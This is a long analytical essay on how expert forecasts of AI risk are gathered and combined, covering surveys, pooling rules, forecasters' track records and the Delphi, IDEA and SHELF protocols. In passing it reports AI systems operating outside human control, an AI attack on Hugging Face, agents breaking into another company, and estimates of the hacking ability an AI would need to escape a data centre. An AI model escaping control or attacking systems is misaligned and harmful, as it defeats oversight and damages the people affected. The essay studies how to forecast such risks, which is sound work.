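The security practitioners gave a higher probability for a much shorter period, but that doesn't necessarily make them more pessimistic, because an AI could operate outside human control for an afternoon and do little harm. When IST asked them about human extinction caused by AI within 50 years, most chose a probability below 1%. Just over a quarter gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050.

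The safety leaders' question was broader in that it covered every cause of extinction, including nuclear war, but narrower in that it counted a loss of power only if it was permanent. The respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, while another asked how much control most people have over their lives even today. The gap between 33% and 25% therefore can't measure how far the two groups disagree, which would require asking both groups the same question.

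Each group also had reasons to lean in a particular direction. A larger sample doesn't reduce this bias, because *b* in the formula doesn't depend on *n*. The foreword to the IST report is therefore wrong to describe its 100-plus experts as "a sample size designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased". The report's limitations section more accurately warns that recruitment through professional networks probably brought in too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. Support for the survey from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, may also have affected who agreed to take part.

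Of the 350 people IST invited, 111 (about a third) completed the survey. Of these, 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more, which is about 97 people if all 111 answered the question. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 28% to 96%, depending on what the other 239 thought, but it is unlikely to be near either extreme.

People who take part in a survey don't always answer every question. IST reported that 61% of respondents who answered two questions about catastrophe put the risk at or above the highest level they would accept. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both, so the 61% is about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. Of those asked about an acceptable level, 24% said they were too uncertain to name one, and they may well differ from those who did.

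Summaries can also slant the results. In Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili calls the respondents "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. But their median estimate was 33%, so at least half thought this would probably not happen. At least a quarter gave 75% or more, and "very confident" describes them much better than the whole group.

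The selection of the AI safety leaders drew objections as soon as the results appeared. One critic argued that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. He guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees had voted on which memos to feature and that many had probably answered the poll before reading them. Even if the memos had no effect, people who thought AI posed little danger would rarely have qualified as leaders in AI safety. The median of 25% is useful evidence of what such leaders believe, but polling many of them doesn't make it more neutral.

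### Shared information and scarce expertise

The IST survey closed on 15 July 2026, one day before Hugging Face announced that an AI had attacked it. None of the 111 respondents could consider the public account of that attack, and asking 1,000 more people would not have changed that. As Tkeshelashvili points out in Mauro's article, the survey had also opened just after the news of Claude Mythos, so the respondents had probably all followed the same striking event.

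Shared information can also make agreement between groups look like stronger evidence than it is. The median security practitioner expected AI with human-level abilities in all fields by 2032. The median safety leader expected AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 by 2033. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, and take this as a sign that different groups foresee the same leap in capabilities. But 93% of their respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and many had probably seen the well-known public forecasts. If they had adjusted their dates towards those forecasts, the match would be weak evidence about AI. Clemen (1987) analysed this problem in *Combining Overlapping Information*. A person who consults several experts with the same information may count that information more than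 once.

Recruiting more widely doesn't always solve the problem, because few people know both how states break into well-defended networks and how frontier models behave. Only 16% of the IST respondents named cybersecurity as an area of expertise, compared with 55% for technology or technology policy. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute says in Mauro's article that her organisation has found national security practitioners very difficult to reach. AI experts also have gaps in their knowledge of AI. In Field's survey, 63% of them had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AIs with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The safety researchers knew the term better but were less familiar with some standard machine learning methods.

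A panel made up only of people with both kinds of knowledge may be small and closely connected. If 12 such people take part, but most work at the same three companies and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they are equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts. A mixed panel of ten with a correlation of 0.3 would be as accurate even if its members' individual error variances were 70% larger. Mixing specialists therefore often helps despite some loss of individual expertise, though not if the specialists are merely guessing. The organisers can also ask each specialist only about the part of the problem he or she understands.

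### Unweighted rules for combining probabilities

Suppose five experts give the chance of a weight theft as 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The simplest way to combine their answers is to take the mean, which is 76.1 ÷ 5, or 15.2%. The median is the middle answer, 5%.

Another method is to average the odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% is 0.25, or one to four, and 50% is 1. For the geometric mean, the organisers multiply the five odds and take the fifth root:

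(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.052632 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/5) = 0.042.

Converting these odds back gives a probability of 0.042 ÷ 1.042, or about 4.0%. The same five people's answers can therefore produce a 4%, 5% or 15% chance of theft, depending on how the organisers choose to combine them after the poll closes.

The three rules respond differently when one expert changes an answer.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | Middle rises from 5% to 10% | Highest rises from 50% to 95% |
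|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 15.2% | 16.2% | 24.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 7.1% |

The mean barely changes whether an expert says 0.1% or one in a million, while the geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to that difference. If a single expert says 0%, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others say, unless the organisers set a minimum. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are, but it can jump when the middle expert changes their answer.

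The mean has the advantage that its results add up. Suppose three experts estimate which state, if any, will be the first to steal a model's weights. They give China 10%, 20% and 60%, and all other states together 60%, 20% and 10%. The medians are 20% for China and 20% for the others, yet the median for a theft by any state is 70%. The corresponding means are 30%, 30% and 60%.

An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that if new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too. The organisers therefore get the same result whether they combine the answers before or after accounting for the evidence. The mean of the probabilities generally lacks this property.

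### Pushing the result away from 50%

Forecasters sometimes "extremise" a pooled probability by raising its odds to a power greater than one, which moves a result above 50% towards 100% and a result below 50% towards zero. Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two justifications in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). First, random errors near either end of the scale can go further towards the middle than towards that end, which pulls the average inwards. Second, each person knows they lack some relevant information, so they stay closer to 50% than someone with everybody's information would.

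The argument about missing information applies only to the extent that people know different things. Suppose an event starts out at 50%, and three experts each find a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Combining the three pieces gives odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If all three had read the same report, the right answer would still be 70%. Broomell and Budescu describe earlier work in which averaging becomes more and more informative when judgements are independent given the true outcome, but not when people share one underlying probability and differ only by chance.

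For rare events, 50% may be the wrong point to extremise from. Suppose three experts all began with a base rate of 1%, and each then found separate evidence that raised their estimate to 5%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 5.2, so all three together would multiply them by about 141 and raise the probability to 59%. Extremising the 5% away from 50% by squaring the odds would instead lower it to 0.28%. Organisers who want to extremise a forecast of weight theft should therefore move it away from the base rate the experts started with. Experts seldom agree on a base rate, which is a good reason not to extremise the forecast at all.

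### Which rule scores best

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* reports that numerous studies have found that simple means and medians do as well as more complex ways of combining answers, or better. The blog post *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* reports a test in which the mean of the probabilities beat their geometric mean, their root-mean-square and every similar average in between, regardless of group size. The test used the geometric mean of the probabilities, which differs from the geometric mean of their odds. Most of the improvement from adding people came from the first few added.

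In forecasting tournaments, combining forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds has tended to be more accurate than averaging the probabilities. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Ville Satopää and colleagues tested an extremised geometric mean of odds on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. This rule was more accurate than several common alternatives, including the plain mean. In 2021, Jaime Sevilla compared the rules on resolved Metaculus questions and found that the geometric mean of odds did better than the plain mean, and that extremising improved it further.

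These results are only weak guidance for security forecasts. Tournament questions usually resolve within months, and many of the events are fairly likely, so a rule can do well overall even if it does badly on one-in-a-thousand events. The best amount of extremising also depends on how much information the forecasters share, so an exponent that suits 1,300 volunteers with varied backgrounds could be much too high for ten colleagues.

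For a single forecast, the better rule depends on the unknown true probability. In the example with five experts, the geometric mean of odds gives 4.0% and the mean gives 15.2%. The geometric mean of odds has the better expected Brier score if the true chance of theft is below the midpoint, 9.6%, and the mean does if it is above.

### When a rare disaster matters most

The rule for combining answers can change whether a company should pay for protection. Suppose a theft would cost $10 billion, and $1 billion of extra security would prevent it. The company should buy the security if the chance of theft is above 10%. With the mean of 15.2%, the expected loss is $1.52 billion, so the security is worth buying. With the median, the expected loss is $0.5 billion, and with the geometric mean of odds it is $0.4 billion, so the security is not worth buying under either rule.

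The case for the mean is strongest when the experts disagree about how the world works. One may believe that a state has already placed an insider at the company, while another believes that no state is interested. If the company thinks that one of the five experts has the right probability, and that each is equally likely to be that expert, the overall probability is the mean of their estimates. The expert who says 50% then adds 10 percentage points to the probability of theft, however low the other estimates are. A colleague who says one in a million can reduce the expected loss only by the small amount that a higher estimate from him or her would have added.

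The geometric mean of odds works better when all five experts have roughly the same view of the danger but find it hard to express as a number, so that their errors multiply or divide the odds. Such errors can be huge, as with the graduates whose median probability of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the answer format changed. With errors like these, the arithmetic mean would give too much weight to whoever happened to err upwards.

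An expert who misuses the scale can also distort the mean. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that some people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. If the fifth expert meant that, leaving out the answer would reduce the mean from 15.2% to 6.5%, and the company would no longer buy the protection. The organisers can check by asking the experts with the highest answers for their reasons, since those answers largely determine the mean. If an expert describes a plausible route for the theft, their answer should stay in the mean, even if nobody else on the panel had thought of that route.

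Readers of published surveys often can't choose how to combine the answers. The IST report, for example, gives the median and the middle half of the answers about AI outside human control, but not the mean, which an official weighing the expected harm would probably want. The survey of 59 AI safety leaders reported both its mean of 34% and its median of 25%. If organisers publish every anonymous answer, readers can apply whichever rule fits their decision.

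## How accurate forecasters of AI have been

People have been forecasting AI progress in scored surveys and tournaments for about a decade, and well over a hundred of those questions have resolved. This record is useful because there is no long list of past weight thefts against which to check a probability of theft. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and their record on what AI would do outside tests is mixed.

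### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Three of these were about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. A fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

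| Result that occurred | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The four results share a cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, so they aren't independent. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI by about 2.5 to 1. Treating them as independent would raise that to about 65 to 1, the ratio of the two columns' products.

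Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. The superforecasters seem to have offset their lower accuracy on AI with higher accuracy on other subjects. On climate technology, for example, they expected less change than the experts and were closer to the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

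Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. But the medians did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that they beat one that assumed no change. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

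The institute also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust. It divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero.

A weak relationship could still exist. With 38 questions, luck accounts for part of each person's score, which makes real correlations harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation were 0.3 and luck caused three-quarters of the variation in scores. The expected correlation in the data would be 0.15, and with 169 people, chance alone can produce a correlation that large. The tournament therefore gives no good reason to prefer either the worried or the unworried forecasters, but it doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant.

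### Earlier tests of AI forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Scores on MATH and other benchmarks ended up far into the upper tail of what experts and superforecasters had predicted. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

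Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Pooling the questions hid both errors and showed no overall bias. The crowd's forecasts were slightly more accurate than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Forecasts were no better on questions with more forecasters, although every question had between 25 and 100.

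Even the scoring can depend on judgement. A Rethink Priorities post scored machine learning researchers' 2016 forecasts of when AI would reach certain milestones. The writer first calculated a Brier score of 0.19, then raised it to 0.21 after changing their mind about two milestones. The revised score is not far below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

### Forecasts for 2025 and the error on Cybench

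At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to make forecasts for 2025, and 421 responded. Most had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
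| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

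The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, seven points too high on a third and 13 points too low on a fourth. The largest benchmark error, 20 points, was on Cybench, from which Dean derived his hacking horizons for *AI 2027*. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and suggested two causes for this error. Some forecasters had called the puzzles hard without extending the existing trend. Others had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

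Dean projected that Cybench scores would reach 100% in December 2026. They would have reached it around May 2027 at the median forecaster's pace of 27 points a year, and around May 2026 at the actual pace of 47. Scores often rise more slowly near the top, so these dates are rough, but they suggest Dean's date was more likely too late than too early. This result doesn't test the later steps of his forecast, which convert a perfect score into a hacking horizon and then project the horizon's growth.

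Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 70% of the ranges for Cybench and 58% for revenue, with an average of 77% over seven questions. Psychologists usually find much more overconfidence than this, but fewer than half the respondents gave a range, and those who did may have been the more careful ones. Each percentage also comes from many people answering one question, and they tended to be wrong together, so the 130 ranges for Cybench amount to a single test of the group's calibration.

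Three other questions were closer to the dangers that concern security forecasters. They were about whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk levels for hacking, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%, and all three levels rose. The medians' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by, and a higher risk level records OpenAI's assessment of its model rather than an actual attack.

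As in the 2022 tournament, people's broader views did not predict their accuracy. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later.

### What the 2026 results have added

LEAP's panellists have also underestimated benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey wave that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hardest programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so one more or one fewer would have changed the score by about seven points. Three correct answers would still have beaten the forecast for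 2026.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked several sets of forecasts in October, including his own as a member of LEAP. In 2025, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

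The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems worth $1 million each, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

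Todd's check somewhat exaggerates the tendency to underestimate AI because he made it in October, when forecasts for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion may still turn out too high. However, the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for the timing to explain. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

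Forecasters who expected very fast progress have done better. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project added a preliminary update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, raising its estimate of AI progress from 65% to about 75% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he checked, although it still predicted faster progress than occurred.

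### A test that AI passed early and a task it helped with less than expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants forecast when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and most expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and the non-profit SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

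The date mattered because the experts' estimate of epidemic risk depended on the test result. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Anyone who had planned around 0.3% until 2030 would have underestimated the risk by the experts' own reasoning. The conditional forecast was more useful here because it didn't depend on getting the date right.

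Forecasters in a later study erred in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had 77 people predict the results of a randomised trial with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from the summer of 2025.

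| Novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |

The forecasters expected the language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner, but the groups were so small that the differences between them could be due to chance. The most accurate forecasters gave a 0.18% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters, so accuracy was again only weakly linked to views on risk.

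People can therefore both underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical effects. A rise in Cybench scores doesn't by itself imply an equal rise in the chance that model weights are stolen. The gap between test scores and practical effects may be smaller in hacking than in biology, since an AI can carry out a whole computer attack without needing a novice to do physical work. OpenAI's agents did break into another company's systems in July 2026.

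### From AI progress to theft and escape

Benchmarks have published histories, so forecasters can extend a past trend, and they often did worse when they ignored it. The theft of model weights has no such history, and benchmark forecasts don't test how well people judge a state's motives, a company's defences or a model's tendency to try to escape.

The track record is most relevant to the part of the security forecast that predicts when an AI will reach a given hacking ability. Forecasters have usually put such dates too late, which is a reason to move them earlier. Multiplying the chance of theft by a similar correction factor would be a mistake, because better AI also helps defenders and the laboratory trial shows how easily people overestimate practical effects.

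*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, notes that superforecasters' skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to others. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how their performance declines on other types.

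Good calibration over many questions can also hide errors in a particular subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the researchers found systematic errors in some very important areas. A market price of 5% for a theft could contain a similar error, even if the platform's overall record is excellent.

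For rare events, a good score can also be almost no evidence of skill. Someone who answered "no" to every question about a publicly confirmed theft of frontier model weights would have a nearly perfect record so far, even if they knew nothing about security.

### How many questions it takes to tell 5% from 10%

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance to every event on a list and another gives 10%, and one of them is right. After 20 questions, the first expects one event and the second expects two, so the outcome will hardly separate them. With more questions, the expected totals move apart faster than chance can blur them. If the organisers want at most a one-in-twenty risk of choosing the wrong forecaster, whichever is right, the number of questions *n* they need is approximately given by

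√*n* = 1.645 × (√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + √(*q*(1 − *q*))) ÷ (*q* − *p*),

where *p* and *q* are the two probabilities. A normally distributed result lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average one time in twenty. For 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 290 questions. The organisers would then expect either 14 or 15 events or 29, and would choose the 10% forecaster if at least 21 happened.

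| Two forecasts to tell apart | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | About 55 |
| 5% and 10% | About 290 |
| 1% and 2% | About 1,550 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 15,700 |

A stricter rule requires the gap in Brier scores to exceed twice its standard error. Under that rule, distinguishing a forecast of 5% from one of 10% takes about 300 questions if 5% is correct and about 580 if 10% is correct.

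If ten companies each supplied one question a year about the theft of their weights, collecting 290 questions would take 29 years. This assumes the outcomes are independent, but a flaw in widely used software could expose several companies at once. By the same formula used for correlated errors, if every pair of outcomes had a correlation of just 0.01, no number of questions could provide more information than 100 independent ones, so the organisers would never reach the equivalent of 290.

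Even forecasts of more frequent events don't always show which forecasters are more accurate. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. The difference varied so much from question to question that two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart by chance 93.5% of the time. In three earlier seasons, the professionals had led by 11 to 20 points, and a single season was enough to show that they were better.

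### What training can improve

Organisers who can't test people on thefts can still teach them to use probabilities. In Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff's *Training for Calibration* (1980), participants made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others.

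Barbara Mellers and colleagues tested brief training in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. They taught people to start from the frequency of similar events, average several estimates and watch for common biases. In 2014, they reported that trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones. Welton Chang and colleagues tracked the effect over four years and found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% (*Developing Expert Political Judgment*, 2016).

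That is a good gain from a one-hour session, and a workshop poll could easily include one. But the tournament's questions were about geopolitics and usually resolved within months. Feedback also works poorly for the smallest probabilities. Someone who says 1% for events that happen 2% of the time would need about 1,550 resolved answers to detect the error. Practice can teach a security expert to stop saying 90% when 70% would be right, but it is little help in telling 0.1% from 0.2%.

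### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can score in time

Prizes for accuracy give people a reason to think hard, but a prize for a forecast about 2100 comes too late. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed another incentive in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organisers form two groups of skilled forecasters that can't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest win.

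The method assumes that the truth is the easiest answer for forecasters to agree on. If a forecaster thinks the evidence supports an 8% chance of theft, and believes the other group is equally capable and has the same evidence, then 8% is also the forecaster's best guess at that group's median. Working harder on the question improves that guess. In the researchers' test on questions that did resolve, forecasters under this scheme were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy in the usual way.

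According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants in the 2022 tournament could earn prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and in some cases also for predicting their peers' forecasts.

Reciprocal scoring works badly when one forecaster knows more than the others. Suppose a former intelligence officer puts the chance of a theft at 60% but expects the other group's median to be 10%. The officer scores best by answering 10%, and the organisers lose the information they most needed. If the officer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other group has the same information and will say 60%, the best answer under squared-error scoring rises only to 20% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%).

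The scheme also rewards people for sharing a mistake. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Anyone paid to match them would have earned more by answering about 2% than by answering 50%. Including people with different information in both groups may reduce this problem, but only if each participant expects the other group to have and use that information.

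Dražen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", published in 2004, gives people a reason to report an unpopular opinion. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will choose each answer. Answers score higher if they turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of a panel say that a state has already stolen frontier weights, but the panel predicted that only 15% would say so, those who said it gain points. However, Prelec's proof that honest answers earn the highest expected score assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, which doesn't describe a panel of ten security professionals. The method also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so a panel that sincerely shared a false belief could still score well.

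## Revising estimates after discussion: Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Training and prizes affect each forecaster separately. Experts can also learn from one another, because one may have read a document that the others missed, or noticed that a question has two meanings. Organisers therefore hold a second round, in which experts see their colleagues' answers and may change their own. However, experts may move towards the group's answers without learning anything, which would increase agreement without adding to the panel's knowledge.

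Delphi, IDEA and SHELF are protocols for running a second round of estimates. They differ in how freely the experts may talk and in who produces the final number.

### Three protocols, step by step

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire separately and never meet. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind the highest and lowest, and the experts answer again. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle, then report the median or mean of the last round. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND published an early trial in 1963, in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 in the first round and from 167 to 360 in the last, but nobody could check whether the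 narrower range contained the true number.

Anonymity stops a professor or a general from swaying the group by rank. The review *Forecasting* (2020) says that anonymity eliminates both groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities. The claim about groupthink seems too strong, because the experts still see where the majority stands and can move towards it.

Delphi studies also lose participants, since each extra round gives people another chance to drop out. If those who leave hold different views from those who stay, the result can change even though nobody has changed their mind. For example, if 272 experts put a risk at 15% on average, and the 58 who later drop out had averaged 5%, the remaining 214 average 17.7%.

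IDEA adds a conversation. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, explain the steps for doctors who plan trials in rare diseases:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence and answers privately, using the four-step question for quantities.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see all the ranges on a chart without names, and a facilitator asks why they differ.
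3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second answer, which counts as final.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

IDEA does not require experts to agree on their estimates. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to score emerging issues, kept the scores anonymous in both rounds, and sought agreement only on what the terms meant. A spoken discussion still weakens anonymity, because an expert who defends the highest estimate probably reveals that it is their own.

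IDEA depends heavily on the facilitator, who must keep confident speakers from taking over and question people at both ends of the range. Anthropic followed up only with employees who had chosen a higher answer about automated research. When only one side has to justify its answers, second-round estimates will tend to move away from that side regardless of the evidence. Jiang and colleagues recommend a facilitator who knows statistics and common biases, and a written script so that repeated sessions run the same way.

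The last step, combining the experts' estimates, can also go wrong. Suppose one expert thinks an AI needs a hacking horizon of 20 to 40 days to escape from a data centre, and another thinks 300 to 600. Many IDEA studies average the low ends and the high ends separately, which gives 160 to 320 days, a range that neither expert considers likely. Mixing the two experts' distributions would preserve both possibilities and give a range from about 20 to 600 days. Jiang and colleagues accept averaging for its simplicity, but note that mixing may perform better.

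SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, gives facilitators templates and software for helping a group of experts agree on one probability distribution. The experts usually start with a dossier of evidence and some training, as they did for *Response (minimum clinically relevant change) in ASD symptoms after an intervention*, a study of autism treatment. Each expert then privately describes their uncertainty as a distribution. In the second round, described in *Dietary reference values for sodium*, the group discusses these distributions and the reasons for them, then agrees on a joint one.

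The experts agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion, even if their own beliefs still differ. Seven experts did this for *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, whose facilitator told them that the result should be neither an average nor a compromise. If six experts guess that an escape needs a horizon of 100 to 300 hours, and a seventh gives a reason for 3,000 that nobody can refute, a simple average gives the seventh estimate one-seventh of the weight. An impartial observer could give it much more.

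A persuasive speaker can also sway the group with a bad argument, and the final distribution doesn't show who disagreed. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of elbow surgery, the facilitator guarded against false agreement by calculating an equally weighted average of the experts' distributions and keeping it hidden from the group. If the agreed distribution became much narrower than this average without a good argument, the facilitator would notice. But the facilitator also chose the three values for which the group had to state probabilities, and such values can act as anchors.

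| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Written and anonymous | Open discussion, private estimates | Open discussion, joint estimate |
| Final result | Median or mean of the last answers | Mathematical combination of second answers | One distribution agreed by the group |
| Panel size | Can be hundreds | 10 to 20 recommended | At most six to eight recommended |
| Best protection | Against rank and dominant speakers | Against misread questions and pressure to agree | Against averaging answers without regard to reasons |
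| Main weakness | Drop-out and limited exchange of reasons | A biased or passive facilitator | A dominant speaker and hidden dissent |

### Agreement can grow without accuracy

Comparing each expert's error before and after the discussion is a misleading test of whether the group's estimate improved. Suppose five people estimate that a company needs 6, 12, 18, 24 and 40 months to reach SL4. Their mean is 20, and the true answer is 30. In the second round, everyone moves halfway towards the mean, giving 13, 16, 19, 22 and 30. The root-mean-square error of the individual estimates falls from 15.4 months to 11.6, but the mean is still 20, which is ten months too low.

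This happens because

average squared error of individuals = (group mean − truth)² + variance of the answers.

Copying reduces the second term and does not change the first. It also halves the standard error in this example, so the panel looks twice as precise. A second round therefore helps only if it improves the pooled estimate. This happens only if people with worse answers tend to move further than people with better ones, or if new information moves everybody in the right direction.

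*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) showed the problem in an experiment that asked 144 students factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and let them revise their answers several times. When students could see other people's estimates, their answers became more alike and they became more confident, but their collective error did not fall. The students saw only numbers, though, while a good Delphi also shares the reasons behind them.

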